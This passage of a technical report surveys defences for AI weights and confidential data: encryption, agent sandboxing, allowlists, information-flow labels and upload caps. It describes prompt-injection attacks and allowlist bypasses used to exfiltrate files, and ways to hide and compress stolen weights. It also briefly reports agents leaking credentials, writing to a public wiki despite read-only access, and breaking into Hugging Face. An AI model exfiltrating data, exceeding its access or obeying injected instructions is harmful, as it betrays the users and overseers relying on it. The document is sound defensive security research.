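| About 20,000 | Calculated from You and colleagues | 2.3 years |
| 1,000,000 | LessWrong estimate, high end | 114 years |
| 2 billion | Christiano's optimistic guess for the methods of 2010 | 228,000 years |

A real box would be slower than these tests suggest. Both teams measured only how long the model took to process a prompt, and writing an answer takes another pass through the model for every token. Their servers also held the weights unencrypted. This setup would protect the client's merger terms but not the model, and Christiano's box needs both to be encrypted. Fan and colleagues also assumed that the server follows the protocol and didn't consider side channels.

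Specialised chips may speed up computation on encrypted data. The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use* reports that in March 2026 Intel demonstrated Heracles, an FHE chip about 5,000 times faster than Intel's best ordinary processors. Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Heracles checked an encrypted ballot in 14 microseconds, while an Intel server processor took 15 milliseconds, about 1,100 times as long.

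Neither figure can be subtracted from the overhead for language models, because You and colleagues already used GPUs, which are much faster at FHE than ordinary processors. Itdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* calls the chip a proof of concept rather than a useful accelerator. For now, FHE suits small, valuable computations, such as checking a ballot or searching a confidential list. The jeweller in Gentry's analogy similarly reserves the gloveboxes for pieces with the most valuable diamonds.

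### Who holds the key

If a cryptographic box worked, whoever held the key would decide whether and when anyone could use a superintelligent system. Critics argue that this concentration of power could be as dangerous as a misaligned AI, even if the keyholder had good intentions. A developer with the only copy of an ordinary model already has much of this power, but a box that nobody else could open would increase it.

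Whoever holds the key could also ignore the checking program. A commenter pointed out in 2010 that someone might decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. Christiano agreed, and hoped that cryptographers could design a restricted key that decrypts only approved answers, so that the original key could be destroyed. FHE alone doesn't provide such a restricted key.

One response to both problems is to divide the key among several institutions. If nine institutions held parts of it and any six together could decrypt, no single institution could release the AI or read a rejected answer. The critics suggest this too, but they would also divide the computation, which they estimate would multiply FHE's overhead by another 100 or more. Dividing the computation seems unnecessary because an FHE server doesn't use the secret key while it computes. The institutions would need to cooperate only to create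 the key and decrypt the result. Terrisse's method does divide the whole computation, but it replaces FHE instead of adding to its overhead.

Dividing the key doesn't stop six institutions from agreeing to do something dangerous. Besides concentrated power, Terrisse worries that if encrypted computing became fast enough, someone could train a dangerous AI on rented computers without the cloud provider knowing. FHE is currently too slow for that.

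## Partitioning the system and restricting where each part can connect

Computing on encrypted data is still too slow for most AI work, so some part of the system has to hold readable data. Designers can restrict what else that part can do. They usually try to prevent any single part from holding secrets, reading untrusted content and reaching the outside world at the same time.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains why this combination is dangerous. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence of tokens, and can't reliably tell who wrote which part. Anyone who gets text in front of the model can therefore try to give it orders, an attack called *prompt injection*. If the agent can also read secrets and send messages, the attacker can tell it to send them those secrets. Some vendors sell filters that they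 claim catch 95% of these attacks, but Willison considers that a failing grade in security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule that an agent may have at most two of the three abilities within one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise it. Suppose the client's lawyer wants a review of the merger terms in light of recent case law. One compartment could browse the web without access to the file, and another could read the file and the search results without a network connection. A single agent could also do both jobs in turn if it permanently lost its network connection before opening the file.

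The rule assumes that the danger comes from what the agent reads, so it allows an agent that reads only trusted text to hold secrets and send messages. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes. It also wouldn't stop the hostile program on the example server, because that program needs only the weights and a customer to send them to. Designers have to keep secrets away from exits, whatever the agent reads, to protect against those threats.

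### What compartments still share

A *container* is a group of programs to which the operating system shows only certain files and processes. All containers on a machine share the same kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a program has to get past the hypervisor to break out. A *one-way link*, or data diode, is typically an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other.

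| Separation | What the compartments still share | How data could still cross |
|---|---|---|
| Containers | The kernel and the hardware | Through a bug in the kernel, or a side channel |
| Virtual machines | The hypervisor and the hardware | Through a bug in the hypervisor, or a side channel |
| Separate machines | A network, and often the same administrators | Over any connection the network allows |
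| Machines joined by a one-way link | A flow of data in one direction | Only in that direction, unless someone carries it |

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that many common sandboxes share the host's kernel. This is risky for agents, which routinely write and run new code. NVIDIA recommends full virtual machines and says their overhead is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model. An option with less overhead is gVisor, a program that acts as a second kernel between the container and the host's kernel. It is safer than sharing the kernel directly but may be weaker than a virtual machine.

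A one-way link into the reading compartment would let the search results in without giving the merger terms a way out. However, the sender never receives confirmation that the data arrived, so most ordinary internet protocols don't work, and the sender has to repeat the data or add error correction. The link also doesn't filter content, so an instruction planted in the search results could still get in and spoil the review. The lawyer needs another way to get the finished review out.

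A shared folder can undo any of these separations. An agent inside a virtual machine might edit a shared configuration file that the user's software later acts on outside the virtual machine. NVIDIA therefore says that agents should never be able to change such files, even with the user's approval. It also recommends rebuilding sandboxes regularly, because they accumulate passwords and confidential files from earlier tasks.

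### Credentials kept outside

An agent often needs to use an account but not to know its password. A separate program, a *credential broker*, can keep the password and give the agent a short-lived token that works only for the current task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends such tokens and advises keeping credentials out of the text the model sees.

A hijacked agent in the compartment can't steal the password, but it can still misuse the account until the token expires. The token should therefore permit only the actions the task requires. If the lawyer's agent only has to read documents, its token shouldn't let it share them.

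### Anthropic's three designs

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it separates its three main agent products from the things they could damage. On claude.ai, the model runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for the session. The agent can't access the user's computer, so it can do little harm, but it also can't work on the user's files in place.

Claude Code runs on the user's computer. Originally, it asked permission to write files, run commands or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, which lets the agent read files and write in its working folder but blocks the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. Since the agent can still read files outside its folder, preventing leaks depends mostly on the network block.

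Three reported flaws in Claude Code bypassed the user's consent. The program read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so an attacker who had written the settings could run commands before the user answered. Anthropic fixed this by making the program wait until the user agrees before it reads the settings.

Claude Cowork is for people who can't be expected to judge commands, so it uses a full virtual machine. The agent can access only the folder the user has chosen, and the user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's password store. At first the program that directs the agent also ran inside the virtual machine, where nothing had the authority to grant an exception. Anthropic moved that program out because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The code the agent writes still runs inside, and Anthropic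 considers the resulting loss of security minimal.

In the February red-team exercise, Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in almost every run. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions in the environment could have stopped this, by blocking the outgoing request or hiding the credentials file. Staff later shared the working prompt on Slack, until someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. They added a marker phrase to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

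### Allowlists

An allowlist names the destinations a compartment may connect to. To enforce it, designers remove the compartment's own network connection and leave it only a route to a proxy, a program that forwards permitted requests and refuses the rest. NVIDIA also recommends limiting which servers the compartment can ask to look up domain names, because a lookup can carry data out.

Restricting an agent to reading a website doesn't prevent leaks, because the address it requests can contain a secret. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI agents with read-only web access wrote to a public wiki. The paper also points out that an allowlist can't account for what the agent has already read. Looking up a case in a legal database is harmless before the agent opens a merger file, but afterwards the search terms might reveal the deal.

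Claude Cowork's allowlist failed in a different way, by letting files out through an approved address. Cowork has to connect to api.anthropic.com, the address through which programs use Anthropic's models, so the allowlist included it. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy let the files through because it checked only the destination.

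Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", because the agent can use every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and allowing api.anthropic.com so that the agent could get the model's answers had also allowed uploads to anyone's account. The same problem affects any large service where outsiders can open accounts, such as a file-sharing site or a code repository, because the address identifies the company receiving the data but not the customer.

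Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that reads requests sent to its API. The proxy forwards a request only if the request carries the token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key no longer works. It also blocks request headers that could make the server fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. An agent that took full control of the virtual machine could probably tamper with the proxy.

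The software that enforces an allowlist can also have bugs. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the security company AIR found a flaw in the network filter of Vercel's sandbox that let agents send data past its allowlist.

### Reading encrypted traffic at the exit

A simple proxy can check where a request is going but can't read the request's contents if the agent's connection to the website is encrypted. The first Cowork proxy therefore couldn't have detected the attacker's account key.

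A *terminating proxy* solves this by ending the agent's encrypted connection at the exit:

1. The designer installs the proxy's certificate in the compartment, so that programs there accept the proxy in place of any website.
2. When the agent connects to a site, the proxy answers and agrees a key with the agent's software.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks its contents, including the full address and any account token.
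4. If the request is acceptable, the proxy encrypts it again and sends it to the real site over a second connection.

This is the same interception that lets a dishonest operator read an unauthenticated Diffie–Hellman exchange, except that here the designer sets it up deliberately.

The proxy then becomes one of the most sensitive parts of the system. It can read everything the compartment sends and receives, including passwords and the merger terms. Anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate any website to the compartment. The proxy must also check each real site's certificate, because the agent's software can no longer do so. If the client wants privacy from the server's operator, the proxy has to run in an attested enclave, like any other component that reads prompts.

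Designers also have reason to doubt a proxy they wrote themselves. Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, gVisor and other widely used components in its products were dependable, but its own allowlist proxy failed.

Terminating the connection removes only the encryption between the agent and the website. Like the hostile program on the example server, an agent that can run code can encrypt the file itself before sending it, or disguise it as ordinary prose. A proxy that refused everything unreadable would miss the disguised data and block many compressed files. The decision to let data leave has to be based on something other than what the data looks like.

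### Labels that follow the data

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares ordinary access control to a gate that only allows or denies an agent the use of a resource. *Information-flow control* also tracks where the data goes afterwards, by labeling each piece of data and carrying the label over to anything made from it.

The best-known rules for such labels come from David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who developed them for the US military in the 1970s. Metere (2026), in *enclawed*, applies them to AI assistants. Each program and each file has a label made up of a numerical rank *r* and a set of categories *C*. Label *a* *dominates* label *b* if

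*r*ₐ ≥ *r*_b and *C*_b ⊆ *C*ₐ

In words, *a* has at least as high a rank as *b* and includes all of its categories. Two rules follow:

- **No read up:** a program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's.
- **No write down:** a program may write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's.

An agent with the label "confidential, merger" may read a public web page but may not post to one. It also may not read a confidential file in the category "tax", even though its rank is high enough. A one-way link from a public network into a secret one enforces in hardware the ban on posting to public networks.

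These rules protect only confidentiality. *SPA* (2026) explains that agent designers combine them with a second set of rules, named after Kenneth Biba, that protects *integrity*. Under Biba's rules, untrustworthy data must not influence actions that require trustworthy input, so a stranger's email, for example, shouldn't be able to make an agent send a payment.

### A file the agent may summarise but not email

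*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft agent system that uses both kinds of label. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and the integrity label marks the data as "trusted" or "untrusted". When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both pieces were.

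Before the agent uses a tool, FIDES can apply two policies. The integrity policy allows an important action only if everything that led to it was trusted. The confidentiality policy allows data to leave only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers.

Suppose the merger file's label allows only the client's lawyer to read it. She asks the agent for a summary. Later the agent reads an email in which an attacker has planted an instruction to send the summary to a rival.

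| Step | Is everything so far trusted? | Who may read the data | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer asks for a summary | Yes | Everyone | Allowed |
| The agent reads the merger file | Yes | The lawyer | Allowed |
| The agent writes the summary and shows it to her | Yes | The lawyer | Allowed, because she is on the list |
| The agent reads the attacker's email | No | The lawyer | Allowed, because nothing leaves |
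| The agent tries to email the summary to the rival | No | The lawyer | Blocked by both policies |
| The agent encrypts the summary and tries again | No | The lawyer | Blocked by both policies |

The last attempt fails because the encrypted copy has the same label as the summary, so the system doesn't have to recognise the merger terms in what the agent sends. If the lawyer wants to email the summary to a colleague, someone with authority has to add the colleague to the list or approve that message.

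A designer can also block a message only if it violates both policies. Costa and colleagues call this a form of *robust declassification*: if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, the system treats the release as intended by the user. Under this rule, the lawyer could email the summary to anyone until the agent read the attacker's email.

That choice would have failed in Anthropic's February exercise because the instructions came from the employee, and FIDES treats a user's messages as trusted. Enforcing the confidentiality policy alone would have blocked the transfer if the credentials file had a label excluding outsiders. Kim and colleagues suggest the stricter setting when the model may misbehave without an attacker, but warn that it is likely to interrupt harmless work more often.

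### Hiding data from the model that plans

Strict labelling soon makes an agent useless. Anything a language model reads can affect any of its later outputs, so the system has to assume each output depends on all of it. Once the agent reads one untrusted email, everything it does counts as untrusted for the rest of the session.

FIDES avoids this by storing restricted data in a *variable*, a named container whose contents are hidden from the planning model. To summarise three emails and send the result to a colleague, the planner requests the emails and receives only the variable's name. It passes the name to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and writes the summary into another variable. The planner then calls the messaging tool to send that variable's contents. The emails can influence the wording of the summary but not who receives it.

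Sometimes the planner needs to know what the data contains, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The quarantined model can then answer only "yes" or "no", which limits an attacker's influence on the plan to one bit.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the two models more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's planner sees only the user's request and writes a complete program before the system reads any data. A quarantined model handles the data, while an interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the policy before each tool call. An attacker's text may affect which branch of the program runs but can't add a step that the planner didn't write.

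Neither method hides everything. Costa and colleagues prove that their labels can stop data from being copied to the wrong place, but an observer can still learn something from which actions the agent takes. If the agent emails a tax adviser only when the price is above a billion dollars, the adviser learns something about the price just by receiving an email. Full noninterference would prevent this, but it would bar the agent from almost any public action after it reads a secret. Costa and colleagues also leave timing and packet sizes out of their model.

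### What labels cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded when FIDES enforced the policies.

Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the policies and 42% with them, averaged over the four kinds of task. FIDES completed 50% with the policies, so hiding data in variables recovered only a small part of the loss. Its lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a model better at reasoning. Some of the failures were intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the integrity policy forbids.

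Early accounts of CaMeL were more optimistic. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. But when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on teams of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks, it reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better models seem to lose less performance under the restrictions, but they still complete substantially fewer tasks.

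Both systems were designed for tools with predictable effects, such as sending an email. A shell command is harder to label in advance because it can start other programs and open any number of files. Flowsh, which shares several developers with FIDES, instead runs each command in a sandbox, records every file the command opens and sends its network traffic through a terminating proxy. The command's output receives the combined label of everything the command read.

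Flowsh holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies or discards them. It has to check network requests before sending them, because nobody can take back data once a server has received it. It also stores labels with the files, so the labels still apply in later sessions.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with other designs on 17 office tasks and 89 programming tasks, using GPT-6.2 Sol, a current OpenAI model. As a worst case, they assumed that once a planted instruction reached the model, the attacker dictated everything the model wrote. In these results, no person was available to approve exceptions.

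| Design | Office tasks completed | Successful attacks | Programming tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 94.1% | 51 of 51 | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox with an allowlist | 76.5% | 3 of 39 | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 of 39 | 2.2% |
| Labels without monitoring of commands | 35.3% | 0 of 32 | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0 of 40 | 61.8% |

The standard sandbox blocked most attacks and completed more tasks than Flowsh. But all three of its failures came from a single attack, which altered a settings file the sandbox should have protected, and an attacker who finds one such gap can use it every time.

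Almost all of Flowsh's losses on office tasks came from the combination that Willison warned about. It completed all 24 runs that didn't need both untrusted and confidential data, but only 6 of the 27 that did. When an ideal supervisor approved every harmless request, it completed 21 of those 27, which raised its overall success rate to 88.2%. It made about 1.2 requests for approval per completed task, while an unrestricted agent that had to ask about every action it couldn't guarantee to be safe made 6.7 requests per task.

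Real supervisors aren't ideal, as the 93% approval rate for Claude Code suggests. Fewer requests may help people pay attention, but Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether people make better decisions with Flowsh. Flowsh also made tasks take 17% to 34% longer.

### When compartments talk to each other

Splitting one agent into several can create new weaknesses where they pass messages to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applications to a colleague. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. An instruction planted in the database had no effect on the first two agents, which treated it as data. But the coordinator put the summary, which still contained the instruction, into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as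 trusted instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Their repair gives agents two separate channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel, and labels stay attached to data that passes between agents. In 949 attack attempts per model, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero with the repair. The repair lowered the completion rate for maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

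More compartments can also keep restrictive labels from spreading, but only up to a point. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents in which any agent that received sensitive data stayed restricted. They counted the tool uses this affected as a rough measure of lost usefulness. Teams that passed every message through a central coordinator did worst, because the coordinator and the agents it contacted received restrictive labels they didn't need.

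Letting agents communicate directly reduced the loss of usefulness, as did adding agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But the number of direct links can grow with the square of the number of agents, and each link needs monitoring. As an example of the risk, Gregory and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agents communicated through shared channels when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026. No arrangement in the simulations eliminated the loss of usefulness, so every system will need some trusted way to remove labels.

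An inference server depends on removing labels more than any other compartment. Its designer can cut off its internet access and let it communicate only with the program that delivers answers. But every answer depends on the weights, so an answer that kept their label could never reach a customer. The server therefore has to remove that label from everything it sends, including any pieces of the weights that a hostile program has hidden in the text.

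## Limiting how much data can leave

Under an *upload limit*, or egress cap, a separate device counts the bytes leaving an inference server and cuts the connection when there are too many. It can do this even if nobody can tell whether the server's answers contain pieces of the model's weights. The weights are very large and useful text is small, so a well-chosen cap could let customers get their answers while making a thief who completely controls the server wait months for the whole model.

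A cap on outgoing data works without anyone having to identify stolen data, even if all the software on the server is hostile. It is also easy to check. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimates that enforcing a cap should take fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a cable that can't carry more than the cap allows.

### How long a theft takes

The basic calculation is

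time to steal = size of the asset ÷ usable outgoing rate

The usable rate is the part of outgoing traffic that the thief can fill with stolen data. The table compares the example server's full output of 1,000 GB a day with a cap of 10 GB a day.

| Asset | Size | Time at 1,000 GB a day | Time at 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 TB | 1 day | 100 days |
| Client's file | 1 MB | 0.09 seconds | 9 seconds |
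| 256-bit key | 32 bytes | 3 millionths of a second | 0.3 thousandths of a second |

No cap that lets the server do its job will protect the file or the key.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, break the usable rate down further. They assume that the thief controls some customer accounts and hides the weights in the answers sent to them:

usable rate = output per user × accounts the thief controls × share of each answer that can hide stolen data

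Caps on how much data can leave suit text much better than sound or video. Suppose the average text user receives ten pages a day, or about 30 kB. A thief who has 10,000 accounts and can use a tenth of each answer to carry stolen data gets 30 MB out per day, so stealing 1 TB takes 91 years. If each user also listens to half an hour of speech a day, at a modest 32 kilobits per second, the theft takes only about 140 days.

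A slow theft is also more likely to fail. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 2%, a thief who needs a week has an 87% chance of finishing, and one who needs 100 days has a 13% chance.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, hoped that an upload cap could do more than slow a thief down. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), he asked whether a company's best model would send out enough data over its whole working life to contain its own weights.

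He argued that a company that used vastly more computing power to run a model than to train it would have done better to put more into training. He therefore expected the best model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training. Under a common rule for efficient training, a model is trained on about 20 tokens per weight. Most of the tokens it processes in use are probably prompts, which don't have to leave the data centre. He concluded that total output would probably be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the model, and that compression might make it smaller than the model.

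As an illustration, he guessed that the weights of GPT-6, then hypothetical, would occupy 100 TB. If the model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. If compression could reduce each token to 0.1 bits, all the books would fit in 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.1 bits per token. At 1 bit per token, the books take up 100 TB, as much as the model. In a small experiment published with the post, Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token but thought reaching 0.1 was unlikely without further measures.

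Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that a cap could cheaply rule out theft that didn't involve a physical break-in, and a 60% chance that compressing and restricting output would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. He said that he was not a security expert and that AI companies had better figures than he did.

The example server sends out about 180 TB in six months, 180 times the size of its model. This is far from meeting the guarantee, so a cap can only delay a leak of the model. Greenblatt expected the ratio to be higher for cheaper models, because companies deliberately make them small and then use them heavily.

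A company that customises a public model can be even more vulnerable, because its only secret weights may be in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Rinberg calculates that a 100 MB adapter could leave in 2.4 hours through a connection that carries 1 GB a day.

### Busier servers, and more of them

Traffic has grown quickly since Greenblatt wrote. A commenter on Rinberg's post noted that Google went from processing about 500 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 to about a quadrillion in July. From figures like these, the commenter estimated that a large data centre now sends out 1 to 10 TB of text a day, and that the leading models are also 1 to 10 TB. Rinberg largely agreed. Within those ranges, sending out a model would take between 2.4 hours and 10 days if it used all of the data centre's output. These are rough guesses from public statements, but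 they suggest that models haven't outgrown their traffic as Greenblatt hoped they would.

Uneven traffic also weakens a cap. If the example server's connection can handle peaks of three times the average, a thief could use the idle 2,000 GB a day to take the model in half a day without delaying any customers. Rinberg suggests a *token bucket*, a limiter that allows short bursts but caps the total over a longer period, such as a day. That total must still be high enough for unusually busy days, so on other days a thief could use whatever customers don't.

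A limit on each server doesn't help much if many servers hold the same model. A hundred servers, each capped at 10 GB a day, can together leak 1 TB in a day if a thief controls all of them and each sends a different piece of the weights. The cap therefore has to apply to the total data leaving through every exit from every place that holds the weights.

Spreading the theft over many conversations makes it harder to notice, but a cap on the total data leaving the server still limits it. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined a leak of 128 bytes per session. At that rate, the example server's weights would take 65 years to leak with 10 million sessions a month, or less than eight months with a billion sessions a month.

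### Smaller copies of the weights

The thief can also shrink the weights before sending them, though lossless compression doesn't help much. Models commonly store each weight in 16 bits, 8 of which are an exponent that sets the number's scale. *Unweight* (Nikulin, 2026) reports that the exponent carries only about 2.6 bits of information, while the other 8 bits hardly compress at all. The file therefore shrinks by about a third.

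A thief doesn't need a perfect copy of the weights. Companies already round weights to fewer bits (quantisation), but they need the result to run efficiently. Brown and colleagues dropped that requirement. They replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entry in a shared codebook, repeated this on the remaining errors, and then repaired the model with extra training. A thief can do this training later, on other machines.

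Researchers reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of its original size, and its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. The training used to repair the compressed model took a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the number used to train the original. A model given the same training from random weights did no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

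For the example server, that would reduce the theft from 100 days to about a week. If the 1 TB file already stores its weights in 8 bits, as a model in service often does, the theft would take two weeks. Brown and colleagues suggest that large models may compress by a factor of 100 or more, which would reduce the theft to a day. The evidence for that is weaker, because they showed that a heavily compressed 70-billion-weight model stayed numerically close to the original, but not that it still worked well.

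Greenblatt had proposed making a long theft harder by regularly shuffling the model's neurons, which can be reordered without changing its answers. A thief who copied pieces on different days would then have to work out each new order to fit them together. Brown and colleagues studied this kind of defence but preferred to mark the weights with a hidden watermark, which takes few resources to add and is fairly hard to remove. A watermark helps the owner prove where a stolen model came from, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

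### Exits that bypass the cap

A cap limits only the connections it covers. Engineers log in remotely to maintain servers, and employees may want to download logs or the results of large tests. Greenblatt suggests putting researchers' machines in a neighbouring data centre with its own cap, so that most of their data never reaches the wider internet. Timing channels also bypass the cap, but they are far too slow to export a model's weights.

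People can also carry the weights out on a portable drive. Greenblatt imagined a building with one entrance, thick walls, searches of everyone leaving, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch each other. He also wanted several independent devices, preferably from different manufacturers, to measure the traffic on the outgoing cable, so that a thief would have to compromise all of them. He considered these precautions worthwhile even though they can't rule out every trick, because forcing a thief to break in physically is a big improvement.

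A thief who controls the server but can't get the weights out can still run the model there without the company's monitoring, as long as nobody notices. Greenblatt thought this was considerably less bad than a full theft, but still a serious problem.

### Caps in practice

In May 2025, along with its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these limits "preliminary" and describes them as more experimental than the company's other new controls. Anthropic didn't publish the limit, and said only that it expected to reach rates low enough to make it very difficult to take the weights before somebody noticed.

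The early benefit was a better ability to detect and respond to intrusions, because Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems, and why, before it could set a limit. The company also saw the work as preparation for moving model weights to networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

Anthropic enforces its cap in the network, so an attacker who takes over a network device could change the limit. The draft standard for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues instead requires a physical limit, under a control called SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". The control applies to every "Weight Enclave", their term for an isolated section of a network where the weights are kept, not a protected area of a chip. Hardware must limit the outgoing rate so strictly that the weights can't leave within an acceptable time, even if every attempt goes undetected.

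The paper leaves each organisation to calculate its own limit from the size of its models and the attackers it expects. It also says the method works only if the model is substantially larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Otherwise, the organisation needs other controls.

This condition is easier to meet at SL5 than on a commercial server. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a company that uses its best models for its own research, on a network with no outside connections. Much of the output can stay inside the Weight Enclave. The company can discard the model's reasoning and send out only the conclusion, or combine thousands of results into a summary. It might send out only the strongest model's plan for an experiment and have weaker models outside the enclave carry it out.

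Training across several sites is much harder under such a cap because the sites have to exchange large updates to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues require anything above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, and they acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible. These shipments would also be a regular route out that the cap doesn't cover, and their safety depends on who holds the key and who carries the drives.

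### Compressing the honest traffic

A company with customers can't simply set its cap at 10 GB a day if they need 1,000 GB of text. But it might fit the same answers into fewer bytes. Greenblatt proposed doing this with a second, weaker model that the company could afford to lose:

1. An outer machine receives the customer's prompt and passes it to the inner server.
2. The inner server writes the answer with the valuable model.
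3. It compresses the answer with the help of the weak model and sends the result through the cap.
4. The outer machine, which has its own copy of the weak model, restores the full text and sends it to the customer.

The compression method, *arithmetic coding*, uses fewer bits for tokens to which the weak model assigns a higher probability. A token with probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. To reach Greenblatt's 0.1 bits, the weak model would have to assign the right token a probability of about 93% on average.

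*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this and two more drastic methods. The last column shows how long a thief using the entire cap would take to steal the example server's weights if the company lowered the cap to fit the compressed text.

| Method | Tested on | Compressed size ÷ original size | Time to steal 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | 1 | 1 day |
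| Arithmetic coding with a standard small model | Real chats | 0.18 | 6 days |
| The same, with adapters for each topic | Real chats | 0.09 | 11 days |
| A shorter rewrite, then arithmetic coding | Maths problems | 0.034–0.039 | 26–29 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | Maths, science and coding problems | 0.0006–0.004 | 250–1,700 days |

Only arithmetic coding gives customers exactly the text that the valuable model wrote. At a compression ratio of 0.09, it uses roughly 1.4 bits per token, which is still fourteen times what Greenblatt hoped for.

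The calculation also assumes that the thief sends the weights uncompressed. With a text compression ratio of 0.09, the example server's cap would be 90 GB a day. If Brown and colleagues' method works on the company's model, the stolen copy would be about 72 GB and could leave in 19 hours, roughly as long as if neither the text nor the weights were compressed. If only the weights were compressed, the copy could leave in under two hours.

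A commenter pointed out to Rinberg that a thief couldn't use the entire cap in practice, because somebody would notice if every customer request failed for 24 hours. Rinberg agreed, and added that a thief who used a tenth of the traffic would need ten times as long to take the same amount of data.

The yes-or-no method works like the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and asks ten questions about its own solution. The large model, Claude Opus, answers yes or no, and Haiku revises its solution. Opus can work out the questions by running its own copy of Haiku, so only the ten answers, one bit each, have to cross the boundary. Rinberg and colleagues looked at the problems that Haiku had first got wrong but a larger model could solve. They report that Haiku then solved 23% to 72% of these on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

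Opus seems to contribute little to these results. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered 36.4% of problems on a coding test, compared with 37.9% with Opus, and 6.5% on a very hard general exam, compared with 7.9%. On competition maths it did better without Opus. The 72% comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku alone recovered 67% of them. Opus could also see the correct answers when it replied, which it couldn't do with a real customer. Rinberg says the method isn't ready for production, and nobody has tested it on open-ended work such as reviewing a contract.

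Even plain arithmetic coding complicates the system, because both copies of the weak model have to calculate exactly the same probabilities. Different chips, or even different batches of requests, can produce slightly different numbers, and one small mismatch can garble the rest of an answer. Rinberg and colleagues limit the damage by restarting the code at regular intervals, but they consider the problem unsolved.

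Streaming adds another difficulty. If an answer is sent ten tokens at a time and each token takes only about one bit, the standard internet headers, which are at least 40 bytes, are much larger than the message. Greenblatt suggests combining many customers' answers into one message and writing a new network protocol for it.

The cap works even if the complicated part isn't trustworthy, though the complexity may put off people who like caps for their simplicity. A faulty compressor can garble answers or produce more data than the cap allows, which hurts customers, but it can't make the weights leave any faster. Privacy is more of a concern, because the outer machine reads every prompt and restored answer, so it needs its own attested enclave.

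### Learning from the answers

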